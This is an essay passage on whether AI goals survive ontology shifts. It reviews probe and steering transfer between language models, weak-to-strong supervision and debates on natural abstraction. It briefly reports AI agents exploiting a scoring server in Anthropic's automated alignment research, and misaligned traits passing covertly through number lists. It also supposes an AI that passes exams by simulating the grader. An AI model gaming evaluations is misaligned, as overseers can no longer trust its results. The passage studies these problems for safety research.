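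Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix and so would give k = 0. The penalty is meant to make the estimates stable, but here it also determines whether sarcasm counts as polite.

More data would be of limited help. If the experimenter added sarcastic texts whose friendliness and formality varied freely, regression would again give a k of about zero, because A's activity doesn't depend on sarcasm. That value would describe A's scores accurately, but the people who labelled texts for A may never have considered sarcasm. As with carbon-13, the extension needs information that the old goal doesn't contain.

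The same limit appears in real networks. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) moved whole sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries of features, from small language models to larger ones. A dictionary from the smallest Pythia model, whose layers are 512 values wide, can read and write in at most 512 of the 768 dimensions of the next model up. It left 17 per cent of the variation in the small model's activity unexplained, and 52 per cent in the larger model's. Even so, training the transferred dictionary further on the larger model took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training a new one to the same high quality. A dictionary can learn its missing features from unlabelled text, but extending a goal to a larger model would also require someone to decide how to value the new features.

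### Between sizes of one family

Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. The two models in each pair shared training data and a tokenizer. The researchers trained the upward and downward maps together, penalizing round trips that did not return to their starting point. De Blanc imposed a similar condition on his corridor, and in both cases a trip through the coarser model loses some distinctions. Going from the small model to the large one and back raised next-token prediction error by less than 1 per cent. Starting from the large model instead raised it by 1.4 per cent for GPT-2, 4.7 per cent for Pythia and 13 per cent for Gemma.

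A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model's full activity was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few dictionary features also transferred well on most of the eight datasets, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

Steering results were less consistent. Chen and colleagues computed a direction for each of 20 European languages in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and transferred these directions to the 9-billion-parameter model. They counted how often the larger model answered English prompts in the intended language.

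| Language | 9B model's own direction | Direction carried from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Estonian | 36% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Carried directions generally worked better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. One possible reason is that the models represent rare languages less similarly, which would fit the finding by Bangachev and colleagues that agreement between networks is weaker for rare words. Another is that the map was fitted on OpenWebText, which contains little Estonian. Refitting it with plenty of Estonian text would help separate these explanations. If too little Estonian text is the cause, the failure is only weak evidence about whether the two models share the concept.

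In the French result, the transferred direction did far better than the large model's own direction, so the large model's own direction was a poor baseline. Many studies report transfer as a share of what the receiving network's own vector achieves, and that share can look high simply because the receiving network's own vector works poorly.

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-2 features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently, while features that track meaning tended to carry over either very well or very badly. People's goals mostly concern meaning, so an average over all features could hide the loss of a feature that a goal depends on.

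### Between families

Sadeghi and Becker measured a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The measure of transfer is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

share kept = (AUROC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

If network B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and a probe carried over from another network has 0.89, the carried probe keeps 0.39 / 0.46, or 85 per cent, of the AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. Three models form six ordered pairs, and each pair was tested on two concepts, giving twelve cases. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent across these cases. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect, and did worse than the carried probes in eleven of the twelve cases.

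Using the wrong rule ruined the transfer whenever Gemma was involved. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86 to 91 per cent of their performance under the probe rule, but between −10 and 17 per cent under the steering rule. Gemma's steering directions had 62 to 81 per cent of their full effect on the other models when carried by the steering rule, but almost no effect when carried by the probe rule.

These are good results for maps that had seen no examples of either concept, but the gap between probes and steering is less certain than the count of eleven out of twelve suggests. The twelve cases are not independent, because they reuse the same three models. AUROC also flattens out near its maximum of 1. Measured by how far apart the two groups of scores are, carried probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent and beat steering in nine cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds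 Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variation on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48 to 70 per cent on fresh Wikipedia text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from any difference between the models.

### Reading a concept and acting on it

Even within one model, the best probe for a concept is usually not the best steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the mean difference (average activity on positive examples minus the average on negative ones) to a version that corrects for how much activity varies among examples of the same kind, which makes it a better probe. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent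 as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness still steered the model, although it was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

The relative importance of the two results for value transfer depends on where the goal is. If an agent predicts outcomes and then scores them with a separate utility function, the score must carry over, so the probe results are the relevant ones. The weaker steering results are a better guide if the goal exists only as a tendency in the network's behavior.

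A carried direction can also work without matching the one the receiving model would have used. Two sentiment directions carried into Gemma barely resembled Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 70 and 72 per cent of its effect. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, explains why such success doesn't prove that two networks do a task in the same way. A map between networks only has to produce some activity that the receiving network can use, and it may draw on directions that had no influence on the first network's behaviour. Grant points to earlier work that successfully connected networks trained on notably different tasks. Grant's alternative exchanges only the parts of the activity that affect behaviour, and requires the exchange to work both ways. In small recurrent networks trained on counting tasks, this test showed that the way networks encode number can differ with the task.

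### What a set of probes leaves out

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that an affine map exists between two networks' final-layer activities if the layers have the same width, the networks give identical output scores for every input, and neither network's output matrix discards any dimension. Each network multiplies its final activity by its output matrix to get its scores, so the scores determine the activity, and one can go from either network's activity to the other's through the scores. The result holds for any architecture, but it covers only the final layer. Identical outputs are also as awkward an assumption for ontology shifts as the agreement on observables that Wentworth and Lorell require. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for networks that nearly agree, but its error bound grows when the output matrix is close to discarding a dimension.

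Lee and Kondor trained eleven probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to monitor text for problems such as toxicity, then used a single map between the models to transfer the probes to Mistral-7B without any labels from Mistral. The map preserved some concepts much better than others. The sentiment probe's AUROC hardly changed, at 0.975 in Qwen and 0.972 in Mistral, but the AUROC of the probe for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

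Lee and Kondor recommend translating only the directions that at least one probe in the set uses. To test how this affects concepts outside the set, they built a set of eight probes, none of them for privacy violations, and then tried to transfer a privacy probe to Mistral. Only 1.4 per cent of that probe lay within the directions the set used, and its AUROC in Mistral was 0.68, compared with 0.93 using a map of the full activity.

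The researchers see the poor result as an advantage, because it shows the user that the set of probes doesn't cover privacy. They call it a "silent failure" when the full map carries a concept well but the probes give no reason to expect this, even though the transfer worked. They could tell that it worked only because they had labels for privacy. After a real ontology shift there may be no such labels, and a method that reports which concepts it covers would then be worth some loss of accuracy.

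### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can make several networks use the same ontology instead of translating between two finished ones. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and decoder out of it. During training, the same features usually had to be active in every model for a given piece of text, and each model's features had to reconstruct the other models' activity.

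The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. Under the main labelling method, only about 17 per cent of features had a clear written description in one model, but those descriptions mostly fitted the other models too. The features' functions matched less closely, with average correlations between models of 0.52 for scores of a feature's role in processing input and 0.48 for its role in producing output. Two models may therefore represent the same concept but use it differently, which matches the gap between probes and steering.

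In the test most relevant to ontology shifts, Ognev and colleagues froze the trained dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different attention mechanism from that of the original models. With the frozen dictionary, it reached 97 per cent of the quality it had with a separate dictionary of its own. An agent might similarly keep its old vocabulary fixed and learn to describe each new world model in it, so that a goal written in that vocabulary would never need rewriting. However, the old vocabulary may be unable to express some of what a new world model contains. The result doesn't show that the models would have converged on these features by themselves, because the training rewarded agreement.

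Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, avoid training new encoders by treating one model's labelled features as an atlas and fitting a simple map from another model's activity to it. A map restricted to rotations and reflections ranked texts by a concept with an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for ordinary linear regression. Using directions from the atlas, they could make a Llama model tell jokes about London or about cats. Ognev and colleagues tried a similar linear method on their own frozen dictionary, but it reached only 67 to 69 per cent of the quality of a separate dictionary, so the simpler method loses a good deal of detail.

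### From a concept to a value

All of these tests measure whether a network can recognise or produce a concept. A value also ranks outcomes, which usually means trading one concept off against another, so a transfer can preserve each concept and still change the ranking.

Suppose a system values a reply by adding its scores on an honesty probe and a politeness probe. A blunt truth scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for politeness, for a total of 1.1. A flattering lie scores 0.2 for honesty and 0.8 for politeness, for a total of 1.0, so the system prefers the truth. If transferring the probes to another network halves all honesty scores and leaves politeness unchanged, the truth's total drops to 0.65 and the lie's to 0.9, so the system now prefers the lie. Measuring the probes one at a time can't detect this error, because each probe still orders texts exactly as before and its AUROC is unchanged.

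Lee and Kondor came closer to testing a ranking when they used their carried probes to choose among answers. The receiving model wrote eight answers to each of 461 prompts, and the probes' combined score determined which one was chosen. This cut the share of harmful requests that got a substantive answer from 39.5 to 19.8 per cent on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent on Mistral. The chosen answer was a refusal for 5 to 6 per cent of harmless requests. A rough ordering of safe and unsafe answers therefore carried over, though more weakly between model families than within one. But ranking answers by harm is easier than choosing between two decent answers that differ in tact and candour.

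A reward model would allow a stricter test. This is usually a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, with a final layer that outputs a single score. That layer, called the reward head, is a linear probe, so its translation into another model is M_BAᵀ w. An experimenter could use the translated head in the second model and count how often both models score the same answer higher, especially where the scores are close. None of the transfer experiments above included this test.

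*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) makes a related comparison between reward models built on different base models. Those built on Llama favoured words related to independence and achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to warmth and connection to others. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical. Two networks can therefore learn the same preferences they are shown and still end up with different values. Where the labels leave a choice open, as with k in the sarcasm example, the base model seems to determine the result.

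### Labels that fit two features

Armstrong's research on concept extrapolation addresses cases where the labels fit more than one concept. In an image task from his company, Aligned AI, every smiling face in the labelled set has the word "happy" printed on it and every unhappy face has the word "sad". A classifier could fit all the labels by learning either the expression or the word. The unlabelled pictures include smiling faces marked "sad". The aim is to find both candidate concepts, use these mixed pictures to distinguish them, and only then decide which one the labels were meant to capture.

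Armstrong and colleagues applied the approach to a narrow agent in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023). In this video game's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so ordinary agents often learn to run right, and they run past the coin when new levels put it somewhere else. Armstrong and colleagues' agent learned to go for the coin in the new levels without any new reward information.

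These tasks show that a network can detect an ambiguity in its goal and keep more than one interpretation open. This improves on methods that pick one interpretation by accident, as ridge regression did with sarcasm. But it depends on having examples in which one feature appears without the other, and on some rule or person to choose between them. Everyone agrees that the coin matters and the right-hand wall doesn't, but there is no such agreement about carbon-13.

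### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Values can also pass between networks without any map, and for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed lists that broke a strict format and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misaligned behaviour also passed through number lists.

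The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose two networks start from the same weights and one is then changed slightly. If the other takes a small training step to imitate the changed network's outputs, on any inputs, its weights can't move away from the changed network's and will generally move closer. The numbers therefore don't need to be related to owls, as long as they carry traces of how the first network's weights changed. A network with different starting weights can't use those traces.

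*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) later reported that positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City passed between model families when the training data was ordinary text instead of numbers. Ordinary text can hint at an attitude in many ways, and models with different weights can presumably pick up the same hints. Trait transfer therefore seems to require a matching base model only for some kinds of data.

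Two networks that started from the same weights are therefore a poor testbed for showing that values carry over because of shared abstractions, since the shared weights could explain the result. How an agent improves itself may also matter. A successor made by further training the agent's own weights might inherit preferences that nobody deliberately transferred. A successor built from scratch could not inherit them this way, so any carryover would depend much more on whatever concepts the two have in common.

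### What varies and what stays fixed

The experiments on language models vary the model family, tokenizer, and size, though the sizes mostly differ by less than a factor of five. Except in a few cases such as Qwen3.5-2B, the architectures vary as little as they did in the comparisons of representations. The networks also learned mainly from human-written text.

Vision experiments can vary the data more. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks on different views of the same scenes, including street scenes. The networks shared no weights, and their views sometimes had almost no overlap in pixels. Each network learned to predict its own representation of one part of its input from another part. A linear map fitted after training connected the two networks' representations, and classifiers could be moved across it by the probe rule without further training.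 Networks trained this way were easier to align than networks trained to reconstruct pixels or to tell images apart, so convergence depended on the training objective as well as on the scenes the networks shared.

In all the experiments that fit a map between two networks, both networks process the same texts or scenes, so the experimenter gets matching pairs of activity. The experimenter has full access to both networks, and their weights stay frozen while the map is fitted. The concept is transferred only once, between networks of broadly similar ability, and people can check the result because they understand the concept in both. A self-improving agent could probably supply the matching pairs by running its old and new models on the same sensor readings, but the other conditions may not hold for it.

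## Does a much larger gap in capability change the problem?

In the transfer experiments, the two networks in each pair predicted the human-scale world about equally well, so neither needed concepts that the other lacked. A self-improving agent might come to predict the world far better than the people who wrote its goal. According to the objection, it could do this only with different concepts. The transfers would then be little evidence about the agent, because it would not share the mechanism that made them succeed.

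### Convergence that leaves people out

One version of the objection accepts that learners converge. A participant in a forum discussion of Wentworth's views pointed out that people's picture of the world contains some error. A system with far less error might need a different ontology, and every ontology accurate enough for it might be very different from ours. Powerful systems would then share concepts with one another but not with people.

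The participant compared people to a four-year-old who thinks that the government does bad things because it has evil people in it, and that replacing them with good people would solve the problem. An adult can follow this reasoning and still see that it has little to do with how governments work. Similarly, a powerful system could predict very accurately what people would approve of, since that is part of predicting people. Giving it the goal of doing what they approve of is harder, because someone has to express that goal in the ontology the system plans with.

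If this is right, growing agreement between networks could mean that they are approaching either human concepts or a shared ontology that lies beyond human concepts. A better test would track whether simple probes for human concepts start to work less well at some point as networks improve. More hopefully, an agent's shifts would become smaller as it got closer to the common ontology, so its later successors should inherit a goal more easily. The dangerous shifts would be the early ones, when the agent leaves human concepts behind.

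*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares Wentworth's views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI. Wentworth expects natural abstraction to hold, but the post works out what would follow if it failed. In the extreme case, the translation of a human concept into the AI's ontology would be too long to fit in the system. An AI whose goal was to keep people around would then use its own concept of people, and might replace us with something that takes fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth calls this oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is long, so people would have to specify it very precisely. In this scenario ontologies also grow more alien as systems become more powerful, so success between small networks would be an upper bound on what to expect later. Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 per cent probability that Yudkowsky is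 basically right.

### An AI that models people as quantum fields

In the comments on the post, Wentworth describes a toy example of a highly capable AI that models the whole world with quantum field theory, the theory physicists use for elementary particles. Its model includes people, because it simulates everything they are made of, but it never reasons in terms of people, companies or approval. To give it a goal about a company, someone would have to specify the company as a configuration of quantum fields. Wentworth doesn't expect a real AI to work this way. The example only shows that a system could deal with people successfully without thinking about them the way people do.

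One commenter objected that the AI could work out human models whenever it needed them, just as a graduate physicist can still solve a mechanics problem without using relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asked why the AI would bother when it could pass an exam by simulating the grader and writing whatever the grader would mark as correct, without considering what the questions mean.

Another participant described how such a system might fail after training. Suppose it has learned to predict a philosopher's judgements. It may have modelled the philosopher's beliefs, the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or the computer memory that holds the philosopher's books. All three models give the same answers during training. Once the philosopher leaves the room and someone overwrites the memory, only the model of the beliefs still yields moral judgements.

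The usual safeguard is to test a network on examples it did not see in training, but these normally come from the same source, so the sound waves would predict them just as well. The participant thought no experiment could reproduce the failure, because it happens where there is no human judgement to compare with. This seems too strong, since researchers can have the judgement as long as the network doesn't. They could fit a politeness probe to one group's ratings in one format and check it against another group's ratings in a different format. This would show whether the probe depended on the first format, but not whether it depended on cues that nobody thought to vary. A system that predicts far better than people may use cues people don't know about.

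If translation between an AI's ontology and ours failed completely, the AI would be unlikely to progress very fast. As another commenter on Wentworth's post argued, an AI that couldn't understand what we want couldn't understand our physics books either. It would have to rediscover science through experiments, which take time and equipment however fast it computes. If it can use our science, it probably has enough of our ontology to understand our goals. A language model is also trained throughout to turn its internal representations into human words, which is one kind of translation. The more plausible danger is an AI that shares most human concepts but differs on a few that matter.

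### When a better theory is not a refinement

A critic of the convergence hypotheses argues that a better theory in physics often changes the old concepts substantially instead of just adding detail. To connect a new theory with an old one, physicists take a limit. They let some quantity in the new theory shrink to zero or grow without bound, and check that they get the old theory back. In a regular limit, the new theory's results steadily approach the old theory's, but in a singular limit, the theory at the limit differs in kind from the theory just short of it.

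A quadratic equation shows the difference:

εx² + x − 1 = 0

When ε is zero, the only solution is x = 1. When ε is 0.01, the solutions are about 0.99 and −101. The first is a small correction to x = 1. The second has no counterpart when ε is zero and moves further away as ε shrinks, so nobody could find it by making small corrections to x = 1.

Something similar happens in optics. Ray optics, which treats light as lines, is the limit of wave optics as the wavelength goes to zero. Where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a teacup, ray optics gives infinite brightness, while wave optics gives finite brightness with a pattern of fine fringes. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such patterns takes ideas from both theories, because waves produce the fringes but the rays determine where they appear. The limit from general relativity to Newtonian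 gravity is also awkward. As the speed of light goes to infinity, the single structure that measures space and time splits into two. Physicists use a later, geometric version of Newton's theory to state this limit precisely.

Singular limits can cause trouble for a goal where the old theory breaks down. Suppose an agent has to keep the light in a room below a certain brightness, which its designers defined in terms of rays. A teacup in the sun would then exceed the threshold, because ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that forms inside the cup. Once the agent learns wave optics, it can calculate a finite brightness for the curve, but it still has to interpret the goal as referring to this new quantity. In this case, people can settle the matter with a light meter.

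None of this contradicts Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which requires two models to agree on certain observables but does not require one to change gradually into the other. For example, ray and wave optics give the same predictions for how light falls across most of a room, and a natural latent over those observations would carry over.

The critic concludes that physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts and range. This fits badly with the quantum-field example, which needs a single fundamental theory to account for everything. If physics is a patchwork, a better predictor would keep the old concepts at the scales where they work and add new ones elsewhere.

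### Physics students and lapsed believers

The old concepts also take less computation to use. Even a system that could calculate the temperature of a cup of tea from quantum fields would waste an enormous amount of computation by doing so. In another forum discussion, one participant gave the example of physics students, who don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Yet the shift is huge, since on one reading of the theory the world is a branching tree of histories with different weights rather than a single history.

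Others replied that losing faith in an all-powerful God can change a person's goals a great deal, and that discoveries about personal identity might too. They also noted that a physics course doesn't make anyone orders of magnitude more intelligent. The first reply seems more important, because physics students keep their everyday concepts and learn what underlies them, while a former believer loses something that many of their goals referred to. The size of a shift may therefore matter less than whether it removes a concept the goal depends on.

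Greater capability still makes trouble more likely, because it brings more shifts. If each shift had an independent 1 per cent chance of damaging a goal, the goal would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred shifts.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known attempt to put a large gap into a testbed came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models much more capable than themselves. They let a small model stand in for the people. First they trained it on correct labels for some task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on these imperfect labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what it could do at best. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

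PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct labels 90, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

The supervisor's labels are like a goal written in an old ontology, and the student has to interpret them in its own. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, a far wider range than in any of the experiments that fitted a map between networks.

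| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to over 40% for small gaps | Fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly flat |

Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to value transfer, and it had the worst results. The results were poor even when the two models were close in size, so the size of the gap can't be the main reason.

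Some simple changes helped. On the language tasks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, raised the median recovery for the widest gap from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. On chess, using a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, also helped. This is encouraging because a self-improving agent would also change in steps, but using intermediate models helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

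Burns and colleagues list two main ways their setup may be easier than the real problem. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting people, so it could learn to reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no special training in predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the large models had probably seen human answers to similar questions in their training data, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text. Burns and colleagues partly checked this second concern by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had never seen labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet.

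The experiments also differ from ontology shifts. All the language models had the same general architecture and training data. The gap in computation was enormous, but the larger models were learning about the same world as the smaller ones, and people already had the concepts that the tasks required.

### Later results on the size of the gap

Results since 2023 conflict on whether a wider gap is worse. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the models are closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. However, the larger supervisor is also a better one, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the gap from the quality of the labels. In the same experiments, larger students made better use of weak supervision. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong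 Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective.

A gap can also do harm in the other direction, when the teacher is much larger than the student. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters was less accurate when trained with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the training method adjusted the weight of the teacher's guidance at each step, the larger teacher produced the more accurate student. The harm therefore depended on the training method as well as the gap.

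*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. Its method creates a teacher by taking the difference between a better and a worse model, both weaker than the student, and applying it to the student's base model. The paper describes this difference as largely independent of scale, and therefore transferable between models of different sizes. This resembles transferring a steering direction, but the method transfers skill in a domain, which a test can measure, rather than a preference.

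In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April 2026, two researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then raised it to 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so the gap was far smaller than the widest in the OpenAI experiments. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated, and concluded that such automated research is practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. The agents could improve their methods because a server scored each one, but after a real ontology shift, no server would have the correct answers needed for scoring.

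### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In chess, the gap extends beyond human ability. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in its network for concepts that people didn't have, then tried to teach people those concepts.

They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector v that used as few of the network's internal values as possible and met the condition

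v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. This vector represents something that the chosen plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether that version played better on new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test whether a concept was novel, they checked whether they could reconstruct its vector better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

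Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 to 16 puzzles per round, this works out at 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The numbers are small, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from general practice or easier puzzles. Some teaching also failed, as when a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before a lesson on giving up material to gain space, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues add that they searched only for concepts that a sparse linear vector can represent.

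The study shows that a superhuman system can have concepts that are new to experts but still within their reach. It can't show how common such concepts are, because it filtered for teachable ones. Concepts that failed the filter aren't necessarily beyond experts' reach, since many may have applied to only one position.

Value transfer goes the other way, from people's concepts to the stronger system, so a less prominent part of the study is more relevant. To check their method, the researchers looked for human concepts in AlphaZero. In one late layer, their vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied the condition on 99 per cent of new examples. The figure was 92 per cent for strategic themes and 76 per cent for concepts taken from the conventional chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero did not learn from human games, so shared human data can't explain this. This result is some of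 the best evidence that human concepts remain readable in a system that has surpassed us.

But chess is a favourable case, because a large gap in skill came with hardly any change at the bottom of the ontology. AlphaZero and its opponents use the same board, pieces and rules, and no discovery about chess could show that bishops don't exist. The new concepts mostly combined or reweighted familiar ones, for example by valuing space and active pieces more than material.

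### Plotting transfer error against the gap

Burns and colleagues ask whether researchers can reliably extrapolate errors across many orders of magnitude. For value transfer, a useful experiment would plot the loss in transfer against the size of the capability gap. The loss could be the share of above-chance performance that a probe loses when carried to the receiving network. The gap should be how much better the receiving network predicts the same data. Parameter counts are a poor substitute, because a small recent model can outperform a large old one.

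The experimenter should keep the original network fixed while the receiving one improves, so that the effect of a smaller gap isn't confused with the effect of a better supervisor. The plot should also have separate curves for different concepts and for rankings of outcomes.

Another curve should show transfer through a chain of intermediate networks. If each step kept 90 per cent of a probe's performance, which is close to Sadeghi and Becker's best results, and the losses multiplied, about 35 per cent would remain after ten steps. But OpenAI's chess results show that several small steps can work better than one large one, so only an experiment can determine whether that benefit outweighs the accumulated losses.

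Even a smooth curve might not continue. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes Wu and Sahai's proof that, in a simplified linear model, a student can switch between generalising well and guessing at random as conditions change. The curve's shape may also depend on the amount of data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that, in trained language models, adding examples labelled by the weaker model eventually eliminates the student's advantage, even when the gap is large.

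The trend in imitation could also reverse. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but human errors might be easy to copy for a model that predicts people extremely well. Experiments with small models as supervisors would not reveal this risk.

A harder problem is that the vertical axis depends on human labels, so nobody can measure the curve beyond the point where people can judge the examples.

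Simulated worlds partly avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows the underlying physics. For instance, researchers could train one network on scenes simulated with ray optics and another on the same scenes simulated with wave optics. They could then transfer a brightness probe between the networks and measure its error near the bright curves, where the limit is singular. This would involve a real change of ontology, with correct answers known under both theories. The experiment could show whether error rises gradually or jumps where the old theory fails, but only for theories that people already have.

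## Does it matter that an agent acts on its concepts and can reinterpret its goals?

Even if an agent kept every human concept through its ontology shifts, it might use those concepts in new ways when choosing actions and thinking about itself. In a 2024 reply to Wentworth's comparison of their views, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's ontology would differ most from ours in these uses.

### Electrons, actions and effort

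Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to match human ones noticeably where they serve only to predict the natural world. Such a system might well have distinct thoughts about electrons. The match should be worse for concepts about actions and affordances (what an object lets someone do). A handle, for instance, is something a person can grip and pull. A system that acts through internet accounts can do other things with the same objects, so it has reason to sort them differently. That would fit Usama and Chang's finding, if it is real, that language models' representations grow less alike once the models start to settle on an answer.

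The match should be worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals as well as on the environment. Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Someone who calls a proof easy is partly describing the effort it took to follow, but people rarely notice this because the easiness seems to belong to the proof. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or only separate what it can predict from what it can't. Yudkowsky allowed, though, that the human notion may be general enough to have a counterpart.

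A reply in the same discussion listed "appealing" as another reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Someone objected to "marriage" because, after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that a couple had never been married while a neighbour might say that they had. But the priest and the neighbour could settle their disagreement by naming the criteria each of them uses, without mentioning effort or feelings, so the two sorts of concept can still be distinguished, though the line between them is blurred.

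Yudkowsky counted both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction from people, including being switched off) as heavily reflective. If he is right, the concepts that matter most for a safe goal are the least likely to survive a change of ontology, and good results with a concept like "electron" would offer little reassurance about them.

### Easy for whom?

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as a person does. But Wentworth tentatively suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any system that has to model people, because they are part of its environment. The AI would use the concept to predict people rather than to track its own effort. Designers could still refer to it, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically.

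Non-agentic networks could show where the two meanings give different answers. How well a language model predicts a text is a little like how easy the text is for it. Suppose researchers fit a probe to network A that picks out the texts A predicts well, and carry it to network B by the usual rule. The carried probe estimates the score A would have given, so it picks out texts that are easy for A. On most texts this makes no difference, because the same texts are easy for both networks. But a text in a language that only B has learned can be easy for B and hard for A. "Easy for A" and "easy for me" then give B opposite answers, and the map between the networks doesn't determine which meaning the original goal had.

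Wentworth also argued that the first uses of a strong AI would need few reflective concepts. The AI would work on hard science and engineering problems, such as running an uploaded human mind on a computer. This would help, since the evidence for convergence is strongest for things like molecules. But an engineering goal still needs limits, and a limit like "don't hurt anyone while you do this" depends on human values.

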